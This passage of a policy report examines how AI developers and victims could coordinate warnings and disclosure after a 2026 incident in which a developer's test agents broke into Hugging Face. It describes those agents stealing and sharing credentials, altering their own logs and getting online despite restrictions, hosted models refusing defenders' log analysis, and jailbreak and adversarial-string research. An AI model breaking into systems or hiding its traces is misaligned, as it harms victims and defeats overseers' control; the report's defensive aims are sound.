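Direct contact between companies is the simplest of these channels and the one that worked on 20 July. Many companies publish a security address, often in a file called security.txt in a standard place on their websites. They mostly use it to receive software bug reports, and they get many of them. A message that reads "your agents are inside our servers" could wait in the same queue as dozens of trivial reports, and whoever opens it can't quickly verify the sender. Some organisations are hard to reach at all, as Anthropic found with one that its models had broken into.

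ISACs have solved much of this problem for their own members. Banks, energy companies and other sectors run these centers to share threat information, and according to the National Council of ISACs, many can issue warnings and take incident reports at any hour. Staff know who their members are, which removes most of the doubt about who is calling. Frontier developers could join the center for information technology companies, and a bank that spotted an attack by an AI agent could warn other banks through the financial one. But ISACs are organized by sector, and a runaway agent can cross sectors. A bank's ISAC has no set way to ask several AI developers which of them is responsible.

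The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposed an ISAC for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Cyber Director. Members would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. More than a year later, it is unclear whether the ISAC exists. Such a center would focus first on the needs of those who use AI in essential services, whereas the problem in the July incident was how a victim could find a developer.

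In mid-July 2026, the week Hugging Face detected the intrusion, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes a clearinghouse that uses AI to find and patch such flaws. This could help with a weakness like the one in OpenAI's package server, which affected a commercial product that other companies also use, but neither description includes tracing an unknown agent to its owner.

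The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has more experience of this kind of work than any other agency, but its role is in doubt. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that urged the government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector under CISA. This would give AI companies access to various federal services and tools. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that CISA was missing from the White House's new AI task force, and that experts thought the group could stumble without it when working with operators of critical infrastructure. CISA is part of the department that was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, so its absence is not a good sign for that proposal.

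On 27 August 2026, the day after OpenAI published its technical report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies issued an open letter on cyber defence (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* describes the letter as a call for a coordinated response to security threats from AI. The signatories listed in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* include Hugging Face, Google and CrowdStrike, but not Meta or xAI. The list also omits Modal, JFrog and Irregular, which all had some part in the summer's incidents.

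The signatories use "coordinated response" broadly. According to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *오픈AI·구글 등 120곳 "AI 사이버 공격 공동 대응해야"*, they want governments to build national and international cyber defence systems, help public services that cannot afford security, and punish hackers more severely. They want AI developers to give operators of essential services access to models and training. These are long-term projects, and companies could complete all of them without agreeing on how to warn one another. The signatories also want developers to provide a way to trace what AI agents do, which is relevant to a live incident. If OpenAI's agents had carried a traceable identity in July, Hugging Face might have known within hours whom to call, but the agents were altering their own logs and might not have kept that identity.

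Experts agree with the signatories that companies need to share more. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible improvements to AI security. Trusted systems for sharing threat information and incident reports ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Plans for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The sample is small, and some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies. Still, the cost-effectiveness ranking suggests that response plans would be an easy place to start.

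Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

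The companies' model for the Standards Authority is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the threat is serious because federal law requires most brokers to belong. An AI developer could presumably leave the Standards Authority over a ruling it disliked and carry on as before. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Its planned work on incidents covers reporting rather than response. The reported plans do not include an emergency line, though an authority with permanent staff and the trust of several developers could run one.

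### What companies have pledged to do

AI companies have also made public safety commitments, beginning with a set that the White House obtained in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Their firmest promise about relations between companies was to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, and four of them kept it within a week by launching the Frontier Model Forum. The signatories agreed that such a forum could help them share information about new risks and attempts to get around safeguards, but they did not commit to sharing any particular fact by any particular time. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems, which makes it easier for outsiders to warn a company but does not oblige the company to warn anyone else.

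The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, had 16 original signatories. They included all six present members of the Forum, as well as xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). Each company promised to publish a framework describing the level of risk it would find intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to that level. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is a commitment to stop, but each company decides when it applies to its own models, using thresholds it has chosen. The only provision on contact with other companies was working "toward information sharing", which the signatories listed among the good practices they supported.

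The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities came two months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that its language about models that hack into systems follows disclosures by three of the signatories. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms in some detail. Each company must:

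- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the work.

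These duties all concern the company's own models. The signatories start from the principle that each company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the only joint activity they agreed to is meeting regularly to update standards and good practice. Under the reported terms, a company whose agents have broken into another company does not have to tell the victim. A competitor with useful evidence does not have to share it, and no company has to answer an urgent message or stop a model because a rival has stopped one.

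The four layers could still shorten an incident like July's, because much of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. A team whose only job is to check that warnings lead to action might have noticed that news of the agents' message board had not reached the leaders responsible for incidents. An outside auditor probably would not have noticed in time, unless it happened to be there that week.

Compliance depends on the companies themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start and that the companies would do more. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers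 the agreement in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. The signatories accept that lawmakers may eventually want to turn its terms into law.

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have both signed the Joint Commitment and joined the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, belong to the Forum but did not sign. Hugging Face has neither signed nor joined. The planned meetings would bring xAI into regular contact with four of the Forum's members. The companies could use the first meeting to exchange phone numbers for their weekend on-call staff.

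## What companies need to tell each other in the first hours

The person who receives a warning on a weekend phone number still has to decide whether the caller is genuine, and then needs enough facts to choose an action within minutes. The caller may have few facts at that stage, and some will probably turn out to be wrong.

### Getting the warning through

Companies should exchange phone numbers that ring whoever is on duty, since a named individual may be on holiday or have left. Email is a poor way to reach someone urgently outside working hours. Hugging Face's disclosure gave a security address for reports, but on the weekend of the intrusion even the company's own alarms went unanswered. According to SANS, a security training company that drew on a debrief Hugging Face gave to security leaders, the alerts arrived at the wrong severity and paged nobody, so an outsider's email might have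 gone unanswered too.

The sender also needs someone with the authority to decide whether to notify affected parties. OpenAI now aims to alert its security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour, and its new response plan will specify who makes that decision. If the decision took another half-hour, a victim could be notified within an hour of the flag.

The recipient has good reason to be suspicious. Phishing emails also use warnings of leaked credentials to push people to act quickly, and a cloned voice can sound like a colleague. The usual check is to hang up and call back on a number exchanged before the incident. The sender can also digitally sign the message with a private key, and the recipient can check the signature with the matching public key it already holds.

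Recipients don't always need to wait for the check. Replacing two access tokens does little harm if the warning is false, so it makes sense to do that at once, without following any link in the message. Shutting down a service is more disruptive, so it makes sense to wait for the check if the warning comes from a stranger.

The warning must also go through a channel that the intruder can't read. By the afternoon of 12 July, OpenAI's agents held every type of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and that night they used a stolen key to join the company's private network. An intruder with this access might be able to read a warning posted on the platform, or post a false one, so responders need phones and accounts that don't depend on the systems under attack.

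Recipients should reply even if they know almost nothing. On 20 July, Hugging Face's reply showed that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A useful reply gives the time, the name of the person in charge, what the recipient has done and anything it has found. Both sides should keep a record with times in UTC, because they will later need to work out who knew what and when.

### What the first message should contain

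A first message can be short enough to read aloud. It needs to cover when the activity occurred, which systems it affected, which indicators to look for, whether it is continuing, what the sender has stopped, what the sender wants the recipient to do, and who may see the message. In this invented example, a developer called Northlake AI warns Packhouse, a company that hosts software for other firms.

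> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. You may also show this to your lawyers and outside forensic firm. This is the duty incident lead at Northlake AI, writing on Saturday at 06:40 UTC (reference NL-114). To check that this is genuine, call the number you already hold for us. We know that between 02:10 and 06:15 UTC today, an agent in one of our tests used two access tokens for your file storage service, ending in 7Qf2 and m81K. We suspect, with moderate confidence because we can't see your logs, that it read private files. The indicators are the hostname build-4.northlake.example and the storage account mira-cache-88. The model was research version R3, in run 5521. It had a command line and a browser, and its hacking filters were off. We ended run 5521 at 06:15 and kept its logs. Other runs are still going and we are checking them. Please revoke both tokens now, search your logs from 02:00, and tell us by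 07:30 whether you see anything after 06:15.

Northlake separates what it has seen from what it suspects, so that a later correction to its guess won't discredit the rest. It gives only the last four characters of each token, which should be enough for Packhouse to find the tokens but useless to anyone else. It also admits that other runs are still going. A company in this position will be tempted to write instead that it has contained the incident, as OpenAI might have written in early July after rebuilding its package server.

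The message leaves out the cause and any discussion of blame. If lawyers approve a template like this beforehand, they will have less to argue about during an incident.

Some indicators go out of date quickly when agents are involved. Hugging Face found that its intruders worked from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and moved their control channel around public services. OpenAI (2026) added that its agents used ordinary websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, which a company can't easily block. Patterns of behaviour may last longer. One of the agents' scripts on Hugging Face's servers fetched a command file every five seconds, and a defender could search for that five-second pattern even after the address changed.

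### Labels and formats for sharing

TLP in Northlake's first line stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use to mark who may see a message. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it. Version 2.0, released in 2022, works as follows.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
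| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Under TLP:AMBER, Packhouse, as a hosting company, could warn customers who needed to protect themselves, but under TLP:AMBER+STRICT it would have to ask Northlake first. Northlake mentions lawyers and forensic experts because the strict label could otherwise exclude them, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on outside experts in July.

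The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. They limit who may see information but not what the recipient does with it, so a rival could study Northlake's message for commercial clues unless another agreement, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, prohibited it. The definitions also don't mention AI assistants. An employee who pastes a TLP:RED message into a hosted model may be disclosing it to the model's developer, which could be the sender's competitor.

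For long lists of indicators, security teams use a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which software can read directly. Northlake's hostname would become the pattern `[domain-name:value = 'build-4.northlake.example']`, with the date it becomes valid and an optional confidence score from 0 to 100. Organisations send each other these records using a companion protocol, TAXII. Packhouse's software could start searching its logs within seconds, and could return a "sighting" if it found the hostname. For two companies and two indicators, a phone call is just as good. The format is more useful when one company must warn fifty others, or when an investigation produces hundreds of indicators.

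STIX has no standard fields for most of what Northlake wrote under "Model". The exact version matters because one name can cover several configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July intrusion without the filters that OpenAI puts on the commercial product. A customer that heard only that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked Hugging Face might have needlessly cut off its own staff's access to the model.

The run number identifies one session of an agent's work, so the developer can use it to find the logs and confirm that the session has ended. Stopping a single run is seldom enough. In July, for example, an agent stole a credential from Hugging Face and posted it on the message board, and agents in other runs reused it.

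An agent's prompt can help the victim guess what the agent is looking for. If Hugging Face had known that the agents wanted answers to hacking tests, it could have first checked the datasets containing those answers. Prompts can be as sensitive as full transcripts, but a one-line summary of the task would often be enough.

A company reporting an incident needs to say what the agent has done as well as what its settings allowed, because a list of permitted tools can be misleading. In OpenAI's test, the agents had no direct internet access but got online anyway.

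Companies can add fields for all of this, because STIX allows extensions. However, the recipient's software has to understand the new fields, so the companies would need to agree on them before an incident.

### Comparing evidence without revealing it

Sometimes two companies don't yet know whether they should be talking, and neither wants to hand over its list of indicators to find out. Hashing partly solves this. A hash function turns any text or file into a short code. The same input always produces the same code, and the only practical way to recover the input is to guess it and check. The companies can exchange hashes of their indicators and look for matches, while the other items on their lists stay unreadable.

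Suppose that Northlake and Packhouse each hash four items.

| Item | Northlake's record | Packhouse's record | Do the codes match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | 40 random characters | The same 40 characters | Yes |
| Storage account | mira-cache-88 | mira-cache-88 | Yes |
| Hostname | build-4.northlake.example | Build-4.Northlake.example | Only if both convert to lower case first |
| Instruction to an agent | List every secret on this machine. | List all secrets on this machine. | No |

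The first two matches would justify a phone call. Companies need to agree on spelling rules, as the hostname shows, because even the smallest change to the text produces an unrelated code. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello world" into a code beginning b94d27b9 and "Hello World" into one beginning a591a6d4.

The instruction is harder to match because agents constantly rephrase what they tell one another. Other techniques can detect similar wording, but they reveal more about the original text and produce false matches.

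Hashing also doesn't hide anything that is easy to guess. IPv4, the older internet numbering system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a good graphics card can hash billions of guesses per second, so anyone who receives a hashed address can recover it almost at once. A random token of 40 letters and digits is safe because it has more than 10⁷¹ possible values. Account names fall somewhere in between.

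Mixing a shared secret key into every hash stops outsiders from testing guesses, but the partner company has the key and still can. Private set intersection addresses this. In one version, the companies turn each item x into a number h(x), and each company chooses a secret exponent, a for Northlake and b for Packhouse. Northlake sends h(x)ᵃ for each of its items, and Packhouse raises these numbers to the power b. Packhouse sends its own items as h(y)ᵇ, and Northlake raises them to the power a. The calculations use a number system in which finding the exponent is impractically hard. If x and y are the same, the results match, because both equal h(x)ᵃᵇ. Neither company can test guesses alone, because it lacks the other's exponent. A dishonest company could still add guesses to its own list, so the companies should limit the length of the lists.

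A trusted intermediary is simpler. Both companies send it their evidence, and it tells them only what matches. Its staff can recognise two versions of the same prompt, and it can compare evidence from six companies as easily as from two. But it would hold sensitive material from competitors, making it an attractive target, and it would need staff on weekends. TechInformed reports that OpenAI has asked the US government for a real-time hub where AI companies and cloud providers could share threat information and urgent fixes. Such a hub would be well suited to matching indicators.

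Even the simplest method might have worked in July. If Hugging Face had spotted the hostname of OpenAI's package server in time and shared a hashed copy, OpenAI could have recognised it.

### When AI models refuse to help investigators

A victim has to find indicators before it can send them to anyone. Hugging Face used AI to extract them from its logs, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried hosted models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code.

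Hugging Face didn't name the models at first, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says the company later identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders were also facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs under its control. It recommends that other companies choose and vet such a model before they need it. Its own team acknowledged in the debrief that it hadn't checked the model for hidden behaviour. Running the model in-house made it less likely to leak data, but a tampered model could still have overlooked a foothold.

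SANS advises most organisations to rent computing capacity for this purpose instead of buying hardware, and to approve the arrangement in advance because setting it up takes weeks. Renting is cheaper but loses some of the advantage of keeping the evidence in-house.

Anthropic already had a free programme through which security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus and Sonnet models, and OpenAI had a trusted access programme. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued that no frontier provider offered verified responders a way around the safeguards, which was a little unfair given these programmes. But OpenAI did not say it had added Hugging Face to its programme until 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

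The providers have since expanded these programmes. On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and covers incident response. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Poireault (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, 2026) that Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face ran into.

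Goller is probably right about reading logs, since filters of this kind blocked Hugging Face. But Blue makes almost no difference for more aggressive work, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests with its filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Responders who want to recreate an attack to check that their repair worked might therefore need Red.

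Anthropic reorganised its cyber verification programme in October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the basic level, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, although Anthropic's models may still refuse some requests from approved users. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The July intrusion spread within hours, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack would get its answer too late.

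A security firm with Defense Access must wait about a week for separate approval to use it for clients. OpenAI has approved partner firms that can use its security models in a client's incident response, and hiring one may be the quickest option for a victim that never applied. Google's programme has more than 650 partners, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. However, Google DeepMind limits its *Fairwind Program* to organisations' internal security teams, and promises eligible applicants only a reply "as soon as we can".

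These checks exist because an attacker can pose as a responder. Logs of an attack look the same whoever submits them, and an attacker could ask a model to "analyse" malicious code to improve it. Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can watch for abuse. A victim would therefore have to leave a copy of its logs, which may include stolen passwords, with another company.

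An attacker can also take over a genuine responder's account. During the July intrusion, the agents collected dozens of API keys for other companies' services from Hugging Face. If one of those keys had given access to a model with relaxed safeguards, the victim's emergency access would have helped the attack. OpenAI now requires hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the intruder who used a victim's AI key for three weeks would have lost access within a week.

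None of the three providers appears to advertise same-day access for a company already under attack. A reasonable approach would be to give the victim a new account on a clean machine, allow its use for reading evidence but not for writing exploits, and have it expire after a few days. The phone line for warnings could also handle these access requests, since staff who have just confirmed that a caller is the victim's incident lead have already done much of the identity check.

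## What coordinated disclosure of software flaws offers

Software companies have warned one another about shared flaws for decades. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately tells the makers of the affected products, and everyone publishes on an agreed date or when a fix is ready. AI companies could do the same when several of their models share a weakness. The process usually takes weeks, though, and works best when attackers don't yet know about the flaw.

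### How CERT/CC handles a flaw

A finder who can't reach a maker, or whose flaw affects dozens of products, can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which handled the two chatbot jailbreaks in spring 2025. CERT/CC describes a typical case roughly as follows:

1. The finder sends a report. CERT/CC checks it as well as it can, and may decline the case if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
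2. CERT/CC contacts the maker and sets a provisional date for publication.
3. The maker develops a fix, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. They also look for "downstream" companies that use the flawed code in their own products, and try to give them the fix before the public gets it.
4. One or two weeks before publication, the maker and the finder comment on a draft notice. The flaw also gets a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.
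5. CERT/CC publishes the notice on the agreed date, and the maker and finder usually publish their own.

Much of the private discussion takes place on CERT/CC's web platform, VINCE (the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). CERT/CC opens a case there and invites the finder and the makers. They can all read the same report and message one another, and the makers can record whether their products have the flaw. This helps competitors because they don't have to find the right contact at each rival company, and a neutral body keeps the record.

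CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days from the first report to publication, whether or not a fix exists, a period introduced in 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). The deadline discourages software makers from ignoring reports and gives people who find flaws less reason to publish on their own in frustration. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter default would help.

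CERT/CC will wait longer to publish if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system, and will publish sooner if the threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the embargo "effectively moot" once attackers are using the flaw, and says everyone involved should be ready to end it immediately and publish whatever advice they have.

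CERT/CC doesn't say how many hours "immediately" allows. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security company VulnCheck cuts its usual 120 days to seven when it finds that attackers are using a flaw. Seven days is still much longer than the 13 hours in which OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters.

A live incident that exploits a shared flaw meets the condition for ending an embargo from the start, so the 45-day period is mostly irrelevant. AI companies would still benefit from the contact list, the shared case file and the practice of publishing advice before a fix is ready.

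### Embargoes, and how one broke

CERT/CC warns that the chance of an embargo failing "grows dramatically" as more parties join, and recommends shorter embargoes for larger cases. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) also expects leaks. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers flaws that affect many makers at once. HackerOne summarises its advice to companies as building processes and relationships beforehand, using a coordinator where appropriate, and responding quickly if news of the flaw gets out early.

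The best-documented example is Meltdown and Spectre, a group of flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in their fast memory. A hostile program could use those traces to read other programs' passwords or, on a shared cloud server, other customers' data.

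Google's researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the first of these flaws on 1 June 2017. Operating systems needed deep changes, which CERT/CC considers one reason for a longer embargo. The companies eventually agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, just over seven months after the first report.

Work on the fix revealed the secret. Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, and late in 2017 outsiders noticed its developers rushing in a change that slowed computers down, without convincingly explaining why. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not need the change and explained which kind of memory access the chips blocked, which was a strong hint about how the attack worked. The technology site The Register published the story on 2 January, and the companies released their findings the next day, six days earlier than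 planned.

The six-day difference was a serious problem for companies that had only just heard of the flaws. The largest cloud providers had been preparing for months, but several smaller ones, including Scaleway and Packet, learned about the flaws from the news. They set up a shared chat channel with their competitors to pool what they could find out. The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, had heard only in late December. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government before the news broke because it had seen no sign that attackers were using the flaws.

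CERT/CC was also outside the group. It first advised people to replace their processors, but soon changed this to installing software updates. A coordinator can't give good advice about evidence it has not seen. Long preparation did not guarantee good repairs either. On 22 January, Intel had to tell customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

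An embargo among the Frontier Model Forum's six members would have similar gaps, since it would leave out xAI, the smaller developers and Hugging Face. It might also leak in a similar way, because people constantly test what chatbots will refuse. If all six companies' chatbots started rejecting the same odd phrase on the same afternoon, somebody would probably work out why.

Two other teams found Meltdown independently while the embargo was in force. CERT/CC advises makers to consider moving faster when this happens, since attackers could find the flaw too. Finding a jailbreak takes no special equipment, so AI companies should expect independent discovery to be common. CERT/CC also advises against punishing people who seem to have leaked a secret, though companies can still choose whom they work with next time.

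### When several AI models share a flaw

CERT/CC has already applied its procedure to AI models. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that relied on questions about a particular period in history. That case involved one company, but the two jailbreaks CERT/CC published in April 2025 affected many more, and the result was somewhat disorderly.

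The CERT Coordination Center published its notice 50 days after the first companies learned of the jailbreaks, close to the usual 45. It wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but it included only DeepSeek's statement. Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies, although its Copilot service was vulnerable to both jailbreaks. The notice has no CVE number. DeepSeek took three weeks to reply. The notice lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak but also lists its chatbot among the affected services.

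DeepSeek denied that the jailbreak was an architectural flaw, but not that it worked. It also said the model had invented the supposedly secret information in the finder's example. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a way to settle such disputes. Developers would state what a model is supposed to do, and an independent panel would decide whether a reported behaviour violated that. Organisers tried such a panel at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. There would be no time for a hearing during a live incident, so companies would do better to agree that a behaviour is causing harm and argue later about how to classify it.

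The table shows how the procedure changes for AI models.

| Task | Ordinary software | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Run the attack on the affected version | Try it repeatedly, since it may work only some of the time and the developer may have changed the model | Try it repeatedly on a copy that stays the same |
| Find out who else has it | Look for the same code | Try the attack, and reworded versions, on other models | Do the same, and also test models that others have built from this one |
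| Reduce the harm | Install a patch or turn off a feature | Add a filter, restrict the model's tools or withdraw the model | Release a safer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one |
| Who has to act | Usually everyone who uses the software | The developer | Everyone who has a copy |

A jailbreak may have no patch, because it rarely comes from one faulty line of code that an engineer can correct. Retraining may not work, and a quick filter can also block legitimate requests, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to read its logs. Withdrawing the model is more reliable but affects every customer. Each company can choose the remedy for its own products, and one with a good filter might reasonably keep running a model that another has to withdraw.

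The flaw may also take a different form in each model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used downloadable models to develop strings of text that made models ignore their safety rules. They then tried the strings on hosted models they had not used to develop the attack. The success rate was 66% on Google's PaLM-2 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude, so a quick test with one string could easily have convinced Anthropic that Claude was safe. Companies should therefore send one another several variants and explain why the attack works, and a company that replies "not affected" should say what it tested.

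That reply should also say which version of the model the company tested, and where. Developers interviewed for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) said they need to know whether someone used a model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined either collect only the model's name or leave other details to an open text box.

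A working example of the attack would help the recipient of a disclosure most. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that disclosures about machine learning should do more to inform users, and should include working attacks more often because defenders may have no other way to tell whether their own systems are vulnerable. But a jailbreak is often text that anybody can paste into a chatbot, so publishing a working example during an incident would immediately help attackers.

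Companies can share the details of an attack privately with other developers and give the public only practical advice. Users of a hosted model can't repair it, but a business that has connected an AI agent to its email can disconnect the agent. To do that, the business needs to know which agent is affected, but not the prompt used in the attack.

Flaws in downloaded models are harder to handle, because the developer can't recall the models and may not know who has them. CERT/CC advises makers who don't know all their downstream users to shorten the embargo, since publication may be the only way to reach those users. If a flaw affects both hosted and downloaded models, the hosted models' developers could add filters first and publish advice for everyone else a few hours later. That would still favour large companies, but much less than the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre did.

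### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of AI and security researchers proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI, summarised in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Outside testers would follow a checklist for responsible research and reporting. Developers would protect those testers from retaliation and pay rewards for reported flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass standard reports to every company affected.

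The researchers have since built part of this. In 2026, many of them presented FLARE-AI, an online form that can send a report to dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases at once. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. Only six fields are compulsory, and one of the opening questions is whether the flaw has already caused harm, which could help recipients identify a live incident.

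In the survey behind FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Finders have to contact each company separately and fill in a different form each time. With a single form sent to all of them, X could have heard about the 2025 jailbreaks on the same day as OpenAI. But a report sent to dozens of recipients is much more likely to leak, so a finder with a dangerous attack might do better to send it only to a coordinator.

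A finder also may not know which models to name. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, someone who spots a problem in one model is usually not checking whether others share it. CERT/CC can check this. FLARE-AI can now send reports to VINCE, where CERT/CC and its sister group, the AI Security Incident Response Team, review them and arrange disclosure to other companies if they think it necessary. This covers much of what the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would do, without creating a new organisation.

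The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the FLARE-AI site as a demonstration. Its creators have not yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. The site delivers some reports by email, which may sit unread over a weekend, so a finder in a hurry should also phone.

Developers' own rules can also hinder disclosure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely. It praises Anthropic's programme covering jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Fable 5 model. Finders don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay them, and the programme doesn't cover other dangers such as biological weapons. Still, letting finders warn competitors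 is a very small burden for Anthropic, and other developers could adopt the same rule immediately.

These programmes mainly handle flaws, but a new industry alliance has proposed SAFE, a channel through which organisations could confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports and notify anyone affected. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early August that the alliance had more than 120 members within about a week of its launch, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Without them, the alliance could tell a victim that others had seen the same agent, but might struggle to find out whose it was.

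*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) goes further by specifying in advance who would respond. The proposal, presented in July, adapts a design by the Federation of American Scientists in which "finders" report to a coordinator, who alerts "defenders". It applies to models that companies use internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the July intrusion. Finders would include a company's own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would receive their reports, and the department's AI testing center would assess them.

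The coordinator would then alert one of four groups of defenders, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control over AI, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a prepared plan for measures such as isolating networks and revoking access. Company staff could serve in rotation but would step aside when their own employer was involved. This makes sensible use of their expertise. However, the defenders would still need the affected company to carry out most of the planned measures.

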